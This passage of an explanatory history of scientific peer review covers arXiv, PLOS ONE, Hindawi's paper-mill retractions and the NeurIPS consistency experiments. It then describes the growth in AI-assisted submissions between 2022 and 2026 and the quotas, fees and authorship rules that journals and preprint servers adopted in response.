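Physics journals did not repeat the ban of 1966. By the time the journals went online, their authors already depended on arXiv, and the American Physical Society endorsed its use in the late 1990s. Ginsparg said in 2017 that he could not think of a physics or mathematics journal that refused papers because they had appeared on arXiv.

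arXiv passed two million papers in January 2022. Scientific American reported that about 200 moderators were then handling up to 1,200 submissions a day, holding roughly 6 per cent for a closer look and rejecting about 2 per cent. Authors complained that arXiv did not explain its rejections. In August 2021 moderators turned down a paper by Chao-Yang Lu and Jian-Wei Pan, two leading quantum physicists, and an outside theorist who read it could not see why. arXiv's policy is to give no detailed reasons, because moderators have no time to referee each paper and its managers do not want to get into arguments. The rejection rate is low by journal standards, but physicists have a saying that a paper that isn't on arXiv doesn't exist, so in such a field even this minimal check determines whether colleagues see an author's work.

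### Judging only whether a study is sound

Biologists took up one part of this model, free access to papers. In 1998 Ginsparg described arXiv at a meeting whose audience included the biologists Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen. The next spring Harold Varmus, director of the NIH, proposed a public archive for biomedicine that included a preprint server. The preprint server was dropped in the discussion that followed. Varmus, Brown and Eisen later founded the Public Library of Science (PLOS), a non-profit publisher whose papers are free to read.

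In 2006 PLOS opened *PLOS ONE*, a journal for all the sciences with soundness-only review. Referees were to ask whether the authors had designed, carried out and described a study properly, and leave readers to judge its importance. The founders thought decisions about importance were close to a lottery. They wanted a place for replications, routine findings and failed experiments, and promised to publish papers within days of accepting them. An academic editor could accept a paper without consulting outside referees.

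In *Reading Peer Review*, Eve, Neylon and colleagues (2021) point out that soundness is also partly a matter of opinion, because a referee has to imagine what might have gone wrong and what other experiment would have been better. They also doubt that *PLOS ONE* would publish a well-designed replication of the boiling point of water. Critics at the time called the system "peer-review lite". Some suspected a financial motive, since PLOS charged authors for each accepted paper and could use the income to support its more selective journals. *PLOS ONE* nevertheless became the largest journal in the world.

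To find out whether referees followed the new rule, Eve and colleagues obtained 229,296 reports written for *PLOS ONE* between 2014 and 2016. The most common length was about 500 words, similar to that of reports elsewhere. Three research assistants read 78 reports of roughly median length and agreed on a label for each of the 2,049 statements in them.

| What the report commented on | Reports out of 78 |
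|---|---|
| Potential, novelty or significance | 60 (77%) |
| Methods | 54 (69%) |
| Experimental design | 44 (56%) |
| Limits of the referee's own knowledge | 15 (19%) |
| Reproducibility | 3 (4%) |

So most referees discussed novelty, which the journal had told them to disregard. The study suggests several reasons. *PLOS ONE* invited remarks on importance to help editors decide which papers to highlight after publication, and authors' claims of novelty may have prompted replies. But most of the comments judged papers by their novelty, and the study also attributes them to habit.

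The 77 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. The label was broad, and only 13 of the 60 reports used the word "novel" or "novelty". Some referees were telling authors to tone down their claims, which is fair under a soundness rule. More importantly, editors could ignore a referee who rejected a paper as dull, and the researchers had neither the manuscripts nor a way to trace how editors used the reports. *PLOS ONE* may well have changed which papers got published even if referees kept writing the same kind of reports.

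The low figure for reproducibility is harder to explain away because the journal hoped to encourage replication. Referees also rarely mentioned methods except to criticize them, and only three reports praised them. When a report doesn't mention the methods, the editor cannot tell whether the referee checked them and was satisfied or never checked them.

### Special issues at Hindawi

The suspicion that fees would corrupt acceptance proved better founded at another publisher. By then, open-access fees had become a large business. Schmaling and Kaplan's polemical *Confronting the Crises in Peer Review and Academic Publishing* (2025) puts the usual charge at $1,500 to $3,000 a paper and cites an estimate that authors paid the six largest companies $1.6 billion between 2015 and 2018.

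Hindawi, an open-access publisher, filled many of its journals with special issues, collections of papers on a single theme. A guest editor from outside the journal proposes the theme, invites authors, chooses referees and recommends what to accept. This lets a publisher increase its output without hiring many more editors, but it gives up much of its control over who reviews which papers.

Paper mills are businesses that produce and sell fabricated or low-quality papers and authorships. Some placed associates as guest editors or posed as real scientists to get the role. Others supplied referees who approved one another's manuscripts. A fake paper could then receive favourable reports and an editor's approval, and its review record would look like any other refereed paper's.

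Wiley, an American publisher, bought Hindawi in January 2021 for about $298 million. In September 2022 it announced 511 retractions after finding rings of colluding referees and editors, and it soon paused the special issues for several months. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in 2023, mostly from special issues. *Nature* counted just over 10,000 retractions across all publishers that year. Web of Science, an index that many universities use to decide which journals count, dropped 19 Hindawi journals in March 2023. That December Wiley said it would stop using the Hindawi name.

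In the 1890s the Royal Society's treasurer had asked for closer scrutiny of papers because each extra one cost the Society money. Hindawi earned money from each paper, so its accounts department had no reason to object to growth. Authors were paying for a certificate that was valuable only as long as universities trusted it, and honest authors in the same journals also lost out when that trust was gone. Fees can't be the whole explanation, because *PLOS ONE* also charged for each paper and published in bulk without a collapse on this scale. Hindawi also relied on guest editors it had barely checked, and the paper mills needed both a publisher eager for papers and a way to choose who judged their submissions.

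### Conferences that recruit their own authors

Publishers of every kind were also running short of willing referees. Schmaling and Kaplan estimate that a thorough report takes four to six hours, normally unpaid. A small group of editors, mainly in health fields, told Kaplan that 25 years earlier they could invite five scholars and expect two or three reports, but now sent 15 or 20 invitations to get two. Acceptance rates were also low in a study of 2,329 Elsevier journals, where women accepted about 36 per cent of invitations and men about 40 per cent.

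The same problem was more acute in machine learning, because the field publishes mainly through annual conferences. All the papers for a conference arrive on one day, and the organisers have about four months to decide on them. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the leading conferences, rose from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021.

From the mid-2010s, conferences increasingly found the extra referees by asking people who submitted papers to review other people's. They also accepted doctoral students who had published little. Organisers built a hierarchy above the referees. In 2021 NeurIPS had more than 8,000 referees. Above them, 708 area chairs each followed about a dozen papers and recommended decisions, and 95 senior area chairs tried to keep standards consistent.

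When submitters also referee, the supply of referees grows along with the papers. NeurIPS had 1,474 referees in 2014, so in both years it had nearly nine for every ten submissions. The Royal Society could not keep pace in this way before 1968, because it took papers from outsiders but drew its referees only from its fellows. The drawbacks of using submitters are that many have little experience as referees and that they compete with the authors they judge for places at the same conference.

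### Two committees, the same papers

Many researchers in the field believed that growth had made the decisions more random. NeurIPS is one of the few institutions to have tested such a belief on its own decisions. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10 per cent of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reanalyses the results. The 2021 chairs ran a larger version, reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They made a hidden copy of each selected paper and split its referees at random between the two copies. The referees did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did, because they had to answer both sets of reports.

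| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee refused | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A disagreement rate of 23 per cent should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If two committees each accept a share *p* of papers at random, they disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 per cent on average, so random decisions would have produced a disagreement rate of 35.1 per cent. Because committees reject most submissions, even two that decided at random would agree on most papers by both rejecting them.

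The share of accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected avoids this difficulty. It was about half in both years, whereas random choice would have produced 77 per cent in 2021. The committees did much better than chance, but for about half of the accepted papers, acceptance depended on which committee reviewed them.

The 23 per cent figure also slightly understates disagreement. It includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reports, and counts them as agreements although no committee made a final decision on them. Without these papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6 per cent. However, some disagreements were mild. The rate falls to 16 per cent if borderline papers count as agreements when an area chair marked them as able to go either way.

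Decisions were least consistent for the most highly rated papers. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

They found no sign that the process had become noisier since 2014, despite more than five times as many submissions. This is the best evidence that using authors and students as referees did not damage the decisions, but it is not conclusive because the 2014 sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept somewhere between 38 and 62 per cent of the accepted papers, a range too wide to rule out a moderate change. NeurIPS had also been growing since about 2010, so the first experiment does not show what the decisions were like when the conference was small.

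Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior members involved why the committees had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 per cent of the responses, the member called the paper borderline and saw no real dispute. In 45 per cent the member stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the member conceded that the other committee was right. Some disagreements were failures of technical validation rather than differences in taste, because one committee had missed a serious fault that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

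Referees' personal taste still seems to account for much of the variation in scores. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: the quality on which the paper's referees agreed, the referee's general harshness or generosity, and the referee's particular opinion of the paper. After removing harshness, they found that the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). In a simulation with this equal mix and three referees per paper, two committees agreed on a little over 60 per cent of accepted papers. Adding referees increased agreement, but by less each time.

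Seven years later, the two chairs also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received. Among the 414 accepted papers, referees' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). They concluded that the referees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

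Cortes and Lawrence warn that reviewers can agree without judging papers well, which matters for any test of a machine referee. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still be useless. Consistent mistakes may be worse than random ones, because an author whose work faces a consistent prejudice will get the same result wherever they submit it.

### Errors planted on purpose

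In a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured how many faults referees miss by putting nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. A consistency experiment can't measure this, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contain. The trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, randomly assigned 607 of the journal's referees to face-to-face training, a self-teaching package or no training. All of them were sent the same three papers over the course of the study. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later review of the evidence.

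Referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the second and third. Training made little difference. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of the referees who recommended rejection reported it, against fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not. So some referees let the papers through because they had missed the main problem, rather than because they had judged it acceptable.

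The usual human benchmark for catching errors, an average of about 30 per cent, is for one referee working alone, but journals normally use two or three. If three referees each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching any given error, together they would catch about two-thirds of errors. The real figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. The trial also covered only errors of method at one medical journal, so it is weak evidence of how well mathematicians check proofs.

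Specific instructions may help more than general training. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared 119 novices, none of whom had refereed a clinical trial, with the ordinary review process for the same 119 manuscripts. The novices, who completed a short online course and used a checklist tool, correctly judged an average of 6.39 out of nine items, such as whether the authors had switched the outcome they set out to measure. The usual referees averaged 5.03. The study measured how well referees judged the completeness of reporting, which suits a checklist, and not how well they judged the quality of the research. But it suggests that a large pool of inexperienced referees can do useful work if an editor tells them exactly what to look for.

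### Reviews without a verdict

If accept-or-reject decisions are this noisy, a journal could stop making them. In October 2022 the life-science journal *eLife*, then edited by Michael Eisen, announced that it would do so from 31 January 2023. It would publish every paper it sent to referees as a "reviewed preprint". The referees' reports appear with the paper, along with a short assessment from the referees and editor and the authors' response if they write one. Authors get two weeks to respond before everything goes online. The assessment covers the significance of the findings separately from the strength of the evidence, an idea that later proposals for new certificates have developed.

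eLife argued in part that rejecting a paper after review wastes the referees' work, because their reports stay in the journal's files and the next journal asks new referees to start again. It also complained that universities often care more about where a paper appears than about what is in it.

William Whewell's plan for printed reports failed in the 1830s because the Royal Society would not publish critical ones. *eLife* committed in advance to publishing those too, but it gave up the simple signal of acceptance and, with it, the power to make authors revise. Editors still choose which papers go to referees, so they now decide on a first reading whether *eLife* publishes a paper at all, and they refuse papers without an expert report.

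The journal *eLife* publishes papers even when its own referees have criticised them, which citation indexes were not designed to handle. In October 2024 Clarivate, the company that runs Web of Science, put its indexing of *eLife* on hold, on the grounds that the journal had separated publication from approval by referees. The two sides settled on partial coverage. *eLife* would send Clarivate only the papers whose evidence its referees had rated at least "solid", leaving out those rated "incomplete" or "inadequate". In effect, Clarivate used *eLife*'s own ratings to restore the distinction between accepted and rejected papers. The journal also lost its impact factor, the average citation count that many universities and funders use to rank journals.

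## The rise in submissions and the limits placed on it, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after *eLife* announced that it would stop rejecting papers after review. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It could draft an academic paper in minutes, while refereeing one still took several hours.

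### What one journal found in its files

The management journal *Organization Science* was one of the first to publish figures on how submissions changed after ChatGPT's release. Its AI task force examined all 6,957 first-round submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *More Versus Better* that submissions rose by 42 per cent after the release.

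That figure compares January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025. Authors could use ChatGPT for a year of the first period, so the comparison may understate ChatGPT's effect. But submissions were climbing before ChatGPT, so some of the increase would probably have come without it. The journal's submissions rose by 20 per cent during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The task force ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial program trained to tell human text from machine text, which gives a score from zero (fully human) to one (fully AI). It counted scores below 0.15 as little or no AI and scores above 0.70 as mainly AI. It also checked a smaller sample of full manuscripts to confirm that abstracts were representative. Papers from 2021 and 2022, before the chatbot was widely available, provided a baseline for false alarms. In an independent test in 2025, the economists Jabarian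 and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between 0.45 and 3.8 per cent of AI texts. Gartenberg and colleagues thank the company for research credits and technical support, so it had some involvement in their study. Pangram tests only the writing, so a paper would score zero if its author used AI for the whole analysis and then wrote the text by hand.

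After ChatGPT's release, the number of abstracts with little or no AI writing fell, while the number of AI-assisted abstracts rose enough to offset that fall and account for the whole 42 per cent increase. The task force concludes that AI caused most of the growth. The timing fits, and a change in how people write would not by itself have changed the total. But the study has no comparison group of authors without access to AI, and once most authors use AI to write, growth from any cause will look like growth in AI-assisted papers.

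Better evidence comes from differences between universities. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas published a list of approved journals, and some business schools changed where they published in response. AI writing later increased more in submissions from those schools. This suggests that authors under pressure to publish in listed journals adopted AI faster, though it doesn't show how many extra papers they wrote.

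The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score for Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. The task force calls this a decline in writing quality, but the formula does not measure the quality of the research. Editors' decisions are more informative, and Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that they desk-rejected AI-written papers "overwhelmingly" and rarely invited the authors to resubmit. New authors and teams from institutions outside the English-speaking countries used AI most, but it did not help them in review and may have hurt them.

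### Fluent papers and invented references

Other studies suggest the same thing was happening elsewhere. On the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for social science), Kusumegi and colleagues compared authors who had adopted language models with authors who had not. Adopters posted 36 per cent more preprints, according to a summary by Gartenberg and colleagues. The data end in June 2024, when the models were much weaker than they are now. Adopters may also have been more ambitious to begin with, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

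In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing went with better peer review results in human-written manuscripts but worse results in AI-assisted ones. An editor sorting papers quickly could once treat sophisticated prose as weak evidence of a careful author, because it took effort to produce. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of publishing, explains more generally that weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily when output takes less effort to produce.

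Two editors on the panel recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) described opposite changes in submissions. Albert had seen more incoherent papers and rejected them faster, but could not tell whether AI was the cause. Xie said conscientious authors were using AI to improve their presentation, so fewer papers were easy to reject at first sight and more went on to associate editors.

Invented references are easier to identify than AI prose. A language model asked for sources may cite an article that does not exist, with plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal. Anyone can check by looking for the article, and if it does not exist, whoever cited it cannot have read it. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers that referees had passed and NeurIPS had accepted the previous year. These were around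 1 per cent of the accepted papers.

A false reference doesn't prove that a paper's result is wrong, and the absence of false references is even weaker evidence that the result is right. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a report that weak manuscripts now arrive with citations that pass automated checks. Invented references may therefore become rarer without the papers getting better.

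### Three Septembers at arXiv

arXiv has the longest record of growth. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its submissions for one month in three different years: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

The number roughly doubled in each interval, but the first interval was eight years and the second was two. The yearly growth rate is the ratio of the two counts, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one:

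- 2016 to 2024: (20,569 ÷ 9,869)^(1/8) − 1 = 9.6 per cent a year
- 2024 to 2026: (40,363 ÷ 20,569)^(1/2) − 1 = 40 per cent a year

Most of the second doubling seems to have come in 2026. *The Verification Bottleneck* gives annual totals of 248,823 for 2024 and 284,486 for 2025, a rise of only 14.3 per cent. The 2025 total averages about 23,700 a month, and the September 2026 figure was 70 per cent above that. A seasonal peak probably doesn't explain the difference, since the September 2024 figure was slightly below that year's monthly average.

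Smaller servers grew too. engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025) reports that the engineering server posted nearly 1,200 preprints that year, up from about 640. Its managers attribute the growth to the server's greater visibility and to AI spam, which they began to notice around mid-year.

### The case against a flood

Some early reports of a surge mistakenly counted revisions of older papers as new submissions. The physics blogger Peter Woit noticed that arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics seemed to have grown sharply, from 780 papers in December 2024 to 1,192 in December 2025. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, pointed out that Woit's search used the date of each paper's most recent version, so a 2023 paper revised in December 2025 would count as a December 2025 paper. Fowlie (2026) found that revisions had jumped early in 2026 in every arXiv category,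 but was sceptical of an AI-generated analysis that attributed this to authors revising with AI.

An economist who blogs as paulgp counted papers by their original date and found much calmer growth:

| Working papers | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| National Bureau of Economic Research | 5% | 9% |

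Only SSRN showed a clear acceleration, from about 5 to 10 per cent, and paulgp considers those data the least reliable. The flat growth rate in machine learning is the most surprising, because one would expect that field to adopt AI first. The field also appears to have been growing fast for years. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2014 and 2021, compared with about 32 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025 (75 per cent in total).

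These modest rates and arXiv's doubling can both be right. The September figures cover papers that arXiv received, while paulgp counted only those it posted, so papers that moderators rejected appear only in arXiv's figures. The growth was also uneven across subjects. Gault (2026), writing for the technology site 404 Media, says that computer science submissions rose sixfold in two years, but Avasthi (2026) attributes that rise to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category within computer science. Avasthi's account is more plausible, because a sixfold rise across computer science, already arXiv's largest field, would have far more than doubled the server's total.

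arXiv's staff are under pressure, but economists and statisticians have not seen a flood of new working papers. AI is the most likely cause of the sudden rise in 2026, because nothing else that changed so quickly would affect so many preprint servers at once. Nobody has yet measured what share of the extra papers is due to AI.

### How many reports each referee must write

Whether more papers mean more work for each referee depends on where the papers come from. Suppose that a field has *N* authors who each produce *a* papers a year, that each paper needs *r* referees' reports, and that a share *s* of the authors act as referees. The field needs *N* × *a* × *r* reports and has *N* × *s* people to write them, so each referee must write:

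reports per referee = (*a* × *r*) ÷ *s*

The number of authors, *N*, cancels out. If a field has twice as many authors, it has twice as many papers but also twice as many potential referees. If the same authors each write twice as many papers, the number of papers doubles with no increase in potential referees.

This formula can be applied to *Organization Science*, which received 6,957 submissions from 11,887 authors. The study counted 10,389 reports on them by 2,519 referees, which was 79 per cent of all reports because it excluded those uploaded as PDF files. The table applies a 42 per cent rise in submissions to the totals for the whole period, first assuming that there are more authors and then that the same authors write more.

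| | Authors | Submissions | Referees | Typed reports per referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual totals, 2021 to early 2026 | 11,887 | 6,957 | 2,519 | 4.1 |
| 42% more authors | 16,880 | 9,879 | 3,577 | 4.1 |
| 42% more papers per author | 11,887 | 9,879 | 2,519 | 5.9 |

The calculation assumes that editors send the same share of papers to referees. Editors at *Organization Science* desk-rejected many of the AI-written papers, so much of the extra work fell on them instead. The calculation also assumes that new authors are as able and willing to referee as established ones. A newcomer may need several years of experience before an editor would ask them to referee, so even growth in the number of authors increases the load for a while.

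The Royal Society's load stayed fairly stable up to the 1930s because more of its fellows took part. The current growth looks more like the last row of the table, since Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply across preprint servers. On the editors' panel, Wang reported inviting about five people to get two reviews. Some referees already do far more than their share, and Xie mentioned a board member who had completed twelve reviews when the journal expected four to six.

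Submissions to AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, roughly doubled, but its committee roughly tripled, so each member had about a third fewer papers (the conference also tried out AI reviews). In the formula, the organisers raised *s*. They could do this quickly because machine-learning conferences recruit their own authors as referees, so the supply of referees depends partly on policy. Papers per author can keep rising, but *s* cannot rise further once everyone qualified is refereeing, and each round of recruitment is likely to bring in less experienced people.

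### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has no referees to recruit, and between 2025 and 2026 it brought in a series of rules to protect its moderators' time.

The first, in autumn 2025, concerned computer science. Each month arXiv had been receiving hundreds of review articles, which summarise existing research, and it said language models had made them easy to produce. Position papers, which argue for an opinion, were also a problem. According to 404 Media, anyone submitting either type now had to include documentation of successful peer review, or arXiv would probably reject the article. The Decoder reports that arXiv did not consider this a new rule. It had never officially accepted such articles, but moderators had let some in at their discretion. arXiv also said it might extend the practice to other subjects.

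A preprint server now refuses papers that have not been through a journal or conference, whereas in 1966 biochemistry journals refused papers that had circulated as preprints. The rule saves moderators work by passing it to referees, who are also in short supply. An author with a timely argument about a fast-moving field has to wait for the referees, post elsewhere or turn the piece into a research paper.

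Two further requirements affected authors who were new to arXiv or did not write in English. In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address in place of an endorsement. An endorsement is easy to get for a doctoral student in a well-known group but hard for someone with no contacts in the field. arXiv had announced the previous November that every paper must have an English version, partly because moderators cannot judge a paper in a language they cannot read. Physics Today counted more than 45 comments opposing the English requirement, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback.

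In May 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if their paper contained unchecked AI output. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence includes invented references and stray chatbot comments that the author forgot to delete, for example a reminder to replace placeholder figures with actual results. arXiv's existing rules allow authors to use AI if they disclose it. A program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses.

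After the year, an author can ask to return. In some cases arXiv then requires the author's submissions, typically the next three, to have already passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but for teams of thousands it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. It also recognises that fake papers sometimes list real scientists as co-authors without their knowledge.

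Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted arXiv could police it at this scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). One critic, Richardson, told Inside Higher Ed (2026) that arXiv was in "a tricky situation" because its mission is to share papers quickly, not to check their quality. The high threshold protects honest authors from a faulty detector, but it also means the ban mostly catches careless authors. Someone who deletes the stray comments and checks the references can still post a worthless paper. Sigurðsson himself says detection tools soon stop being useful, because AI improves and authors adapt to what arXiv does.

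### Two papers a month

From 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, across all subjects. Papers that moderators reject count towards the limit, but papers withdrawn by the author before arXiv announces them do not. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week, which starts after the fifth version.

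Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond it. With that limit gone, arXiv wanted a "stopgap" while it improved its tools and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions had also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a relatively small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of low-quality papers. As a result, other people's papers could wait for days or weeks.

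Avasthi wrote the fullest objection, and disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had organised it from notes. Avasthi argues that if a small group causes the trouble, arXiv should deal only with that group. The rule barely affects a paper mill, which can rotate the names it submits under, but it does affect a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline. Avasthi also thinks that small or unfinished results are what preprint servers are for, and would rather arXiv used AI to check papers against their data and code.

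The loophole is real, and the blogger telescoper (2026) also expected large collaborations to get round the limit by having different members submit. When the Royal Society limited the length of papers in the 1890s, its authors routinely broke the rule. But counting every co-author would be unfair in a different way, because one prolific supervisor could use up all their students' allowances. Dietterich's argument about fairness has some force even if the rule is crude, because moderators' time is limited and without a cap the people who submit most get most of it.

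Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. Growth of 40 per cent a year would have produced about 41,500 papers, so the cap made no visible difference to the total. This is not very surprising, since the cap does not affect anyone who posts one or two papers a month. A single month is a short test, and the total does not show whether moderators now spend less time on the heaviest submitters.

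### Limits at journals and conferences

Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, lists several journals that introduced their own limits. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* did so after its submissions tripled in a year and many people sent four to six papers within a week or two.

| Venue | Rule |
|---|---|
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Annual quota per author, with a formula for shared papers, from July 2026 |
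| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | Three submissions a year for every listed author, with no more than two desk rejections, from January 2027 |
| *The Accounting Review* | Eight first-round submissions per author in any 24 months |
| *California Management Review* | Submission fee from September 2026, after caps had proved insufficient |

The International Conference on Learning Representations, another large machine-learning conference, has also announced per-author limits for 2027. The public administration journal counts each submission against every listed author, which closes arXiv's loophole but makes an author's allowance depend on what their co-authors submit. The journal's separate limit on desk rejections penalises weak submissions, but an author whose work is merely unusual may also reach it.

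In 2025 two other publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, both open-access, tightened their policies on studies that reuse publicly available health datasets such as NHANES, the American government's survey of health and nutrition. The survey records many measurements for each person, and anyone can download it and test whether one of them is associated with a disease. Someone who tests 100 unrelated pairs of measurement and disease at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about five false findings, and AI can write a paper on each from the same template.

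A stricter policy can require evidence beyond a single association, such as confirmation in separate data. Unlike a limit on submissions per author, this deals directly with false findings. It is hardest on researchers who can't afford to collect their own data, who are among those public datasets help most.

### Fees, quotas and delay

Suppose a published paper is worth $5,000 to its author, and writing and submitting it costs $500 in time. The author will submit if the chance of acceptance is above 10 per cent. If AI cuts the cost to $100, a chance above 2 per cent is enough, and many weak papers become worth sending. An editor can restore the old threshold by charging a $400 submission fee.

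Poor reviewing increases submissions, as easier writing does. When tired referees make more mistakes, weak papers have a better chance of getting through, so more authors submit them and the referees become more tired. A journal can therefore get worse even if nobody's standards have changed. According to Bichler and Gopal, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) show how rising volume and falling accuracy reinforce each other in this way.

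Delay works against this cycle. Lawford cites economists who argue that slow decisions can deter weak submissions, because an author may not want to tie up a weak paper for months. At some leading economics journals, the average time from submission to acceptance exceeds two years. A long wait also harms researchers with good papers, especially young researchers who need a publication before a contract ends. Unlike a fee, it raises no money. In an earlier model, Cotton (2013) found that moderate fees combined with some delay screened papers best.

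Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) work out how high fees should be, and how much reviewing capacity a journal should have, as AI drives up submissions. Lawford compares a fee and a quota that send referees the same number of papers, and asks which sends better ones. The answer depends on how much the burden of the fee varies among authors.

If authors each have eight drafts, with values spread evenly between zero and one, and submit everything, the average value is 0.5. Under a quota of two, each author submits the best two, and the average rises to 0.83 by Lawford's formula. A fee that produces the same number of submissions does slightly better if it deters all authors equally. They then submit only drafts above 0.75, for an average of 0.875. The average is higher because the number of papers each author submits can vary with how many good drafts they have.

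Now suppose that the fee is twice as great a burden for half of the authors, perhaps because they have no grant to pay it. To keep the number of submissions the same, the fee must rise so much that this half submits nothing. The other half submits four drafts each, with an average value of 0.75. The quota now gives referees better papers than the fee does, and it excludes no one.

Smaller differences between authors are enough to favour the quota. With ten drafts and a quota of two, it does better than the fee once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15 per cent of its average. This assumes that all authors are equally good on average. The fee performs better if the authors who feel it least also write the best papers, and worse if strong researchers have little money.

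A quota works in this model only if authors know which of their own papers are best, and they seem to be fairly good at this. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than referees' scores did. Authors are much worse at judging their chances of acceptance. At another computer science conference, they typically expected a 70 per cent chance, when the real rate was about 25 per cent. This weakens the case for submission fees, because overconfident authors will pay them.

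There is little evidence from real submission fees. The American Economic Association raised its fee for non-members from $200 to $300 between 2019 and 2020, and in 2025 submissions to its main journal were still below their 2018 peak. paulgp thinks the price may have put authors off, though the pandemic began at about the same time. A submission fee brings in the same amount whatever the editor decides, so it at least avoids the incentive to accept papers that did so much damage at Hindawi.

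Lawford's model has only one place to submit, but a paper that one journal turns away can go to another. Fourie (2026), whom Lawford cites, concludes that fees reduce the total demand for referees only if they persuade some authors to try fewer journals. Authors can also submit the same work to several places at once. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a demonstration that generated three differently worded versions of a manuscript, each in roughly two hours and each below the warning thresholds for copied text. A limit at one journal would not stop an author from sending the other two versions elsewhere.

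## Rules on AI authorship and disclosure, 2023 to 2026

Journals have made rules about who can be listed as an author and what authors must disclose about their use of AI. They wrote the main ones within about six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

By January 2023, at least four papers and preprints had named ChatGPT as an author. Siobhan O'Connor, a nursing researcher, listed it as co-author of an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*, but the journal removed it in a correction. A preprint about how well ChatGPT answered questions from the American medical licensing exam also listed it, but the study appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* that February with only its human authors.

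On 24 January 2023, *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, and that researchers who used one should say so in the methods or acknowledgements. Two days later Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, went further and banned AI-generated text and images. *Science* dropped its ban on text before the end of the year and now asks authors to declare AI help with writing.

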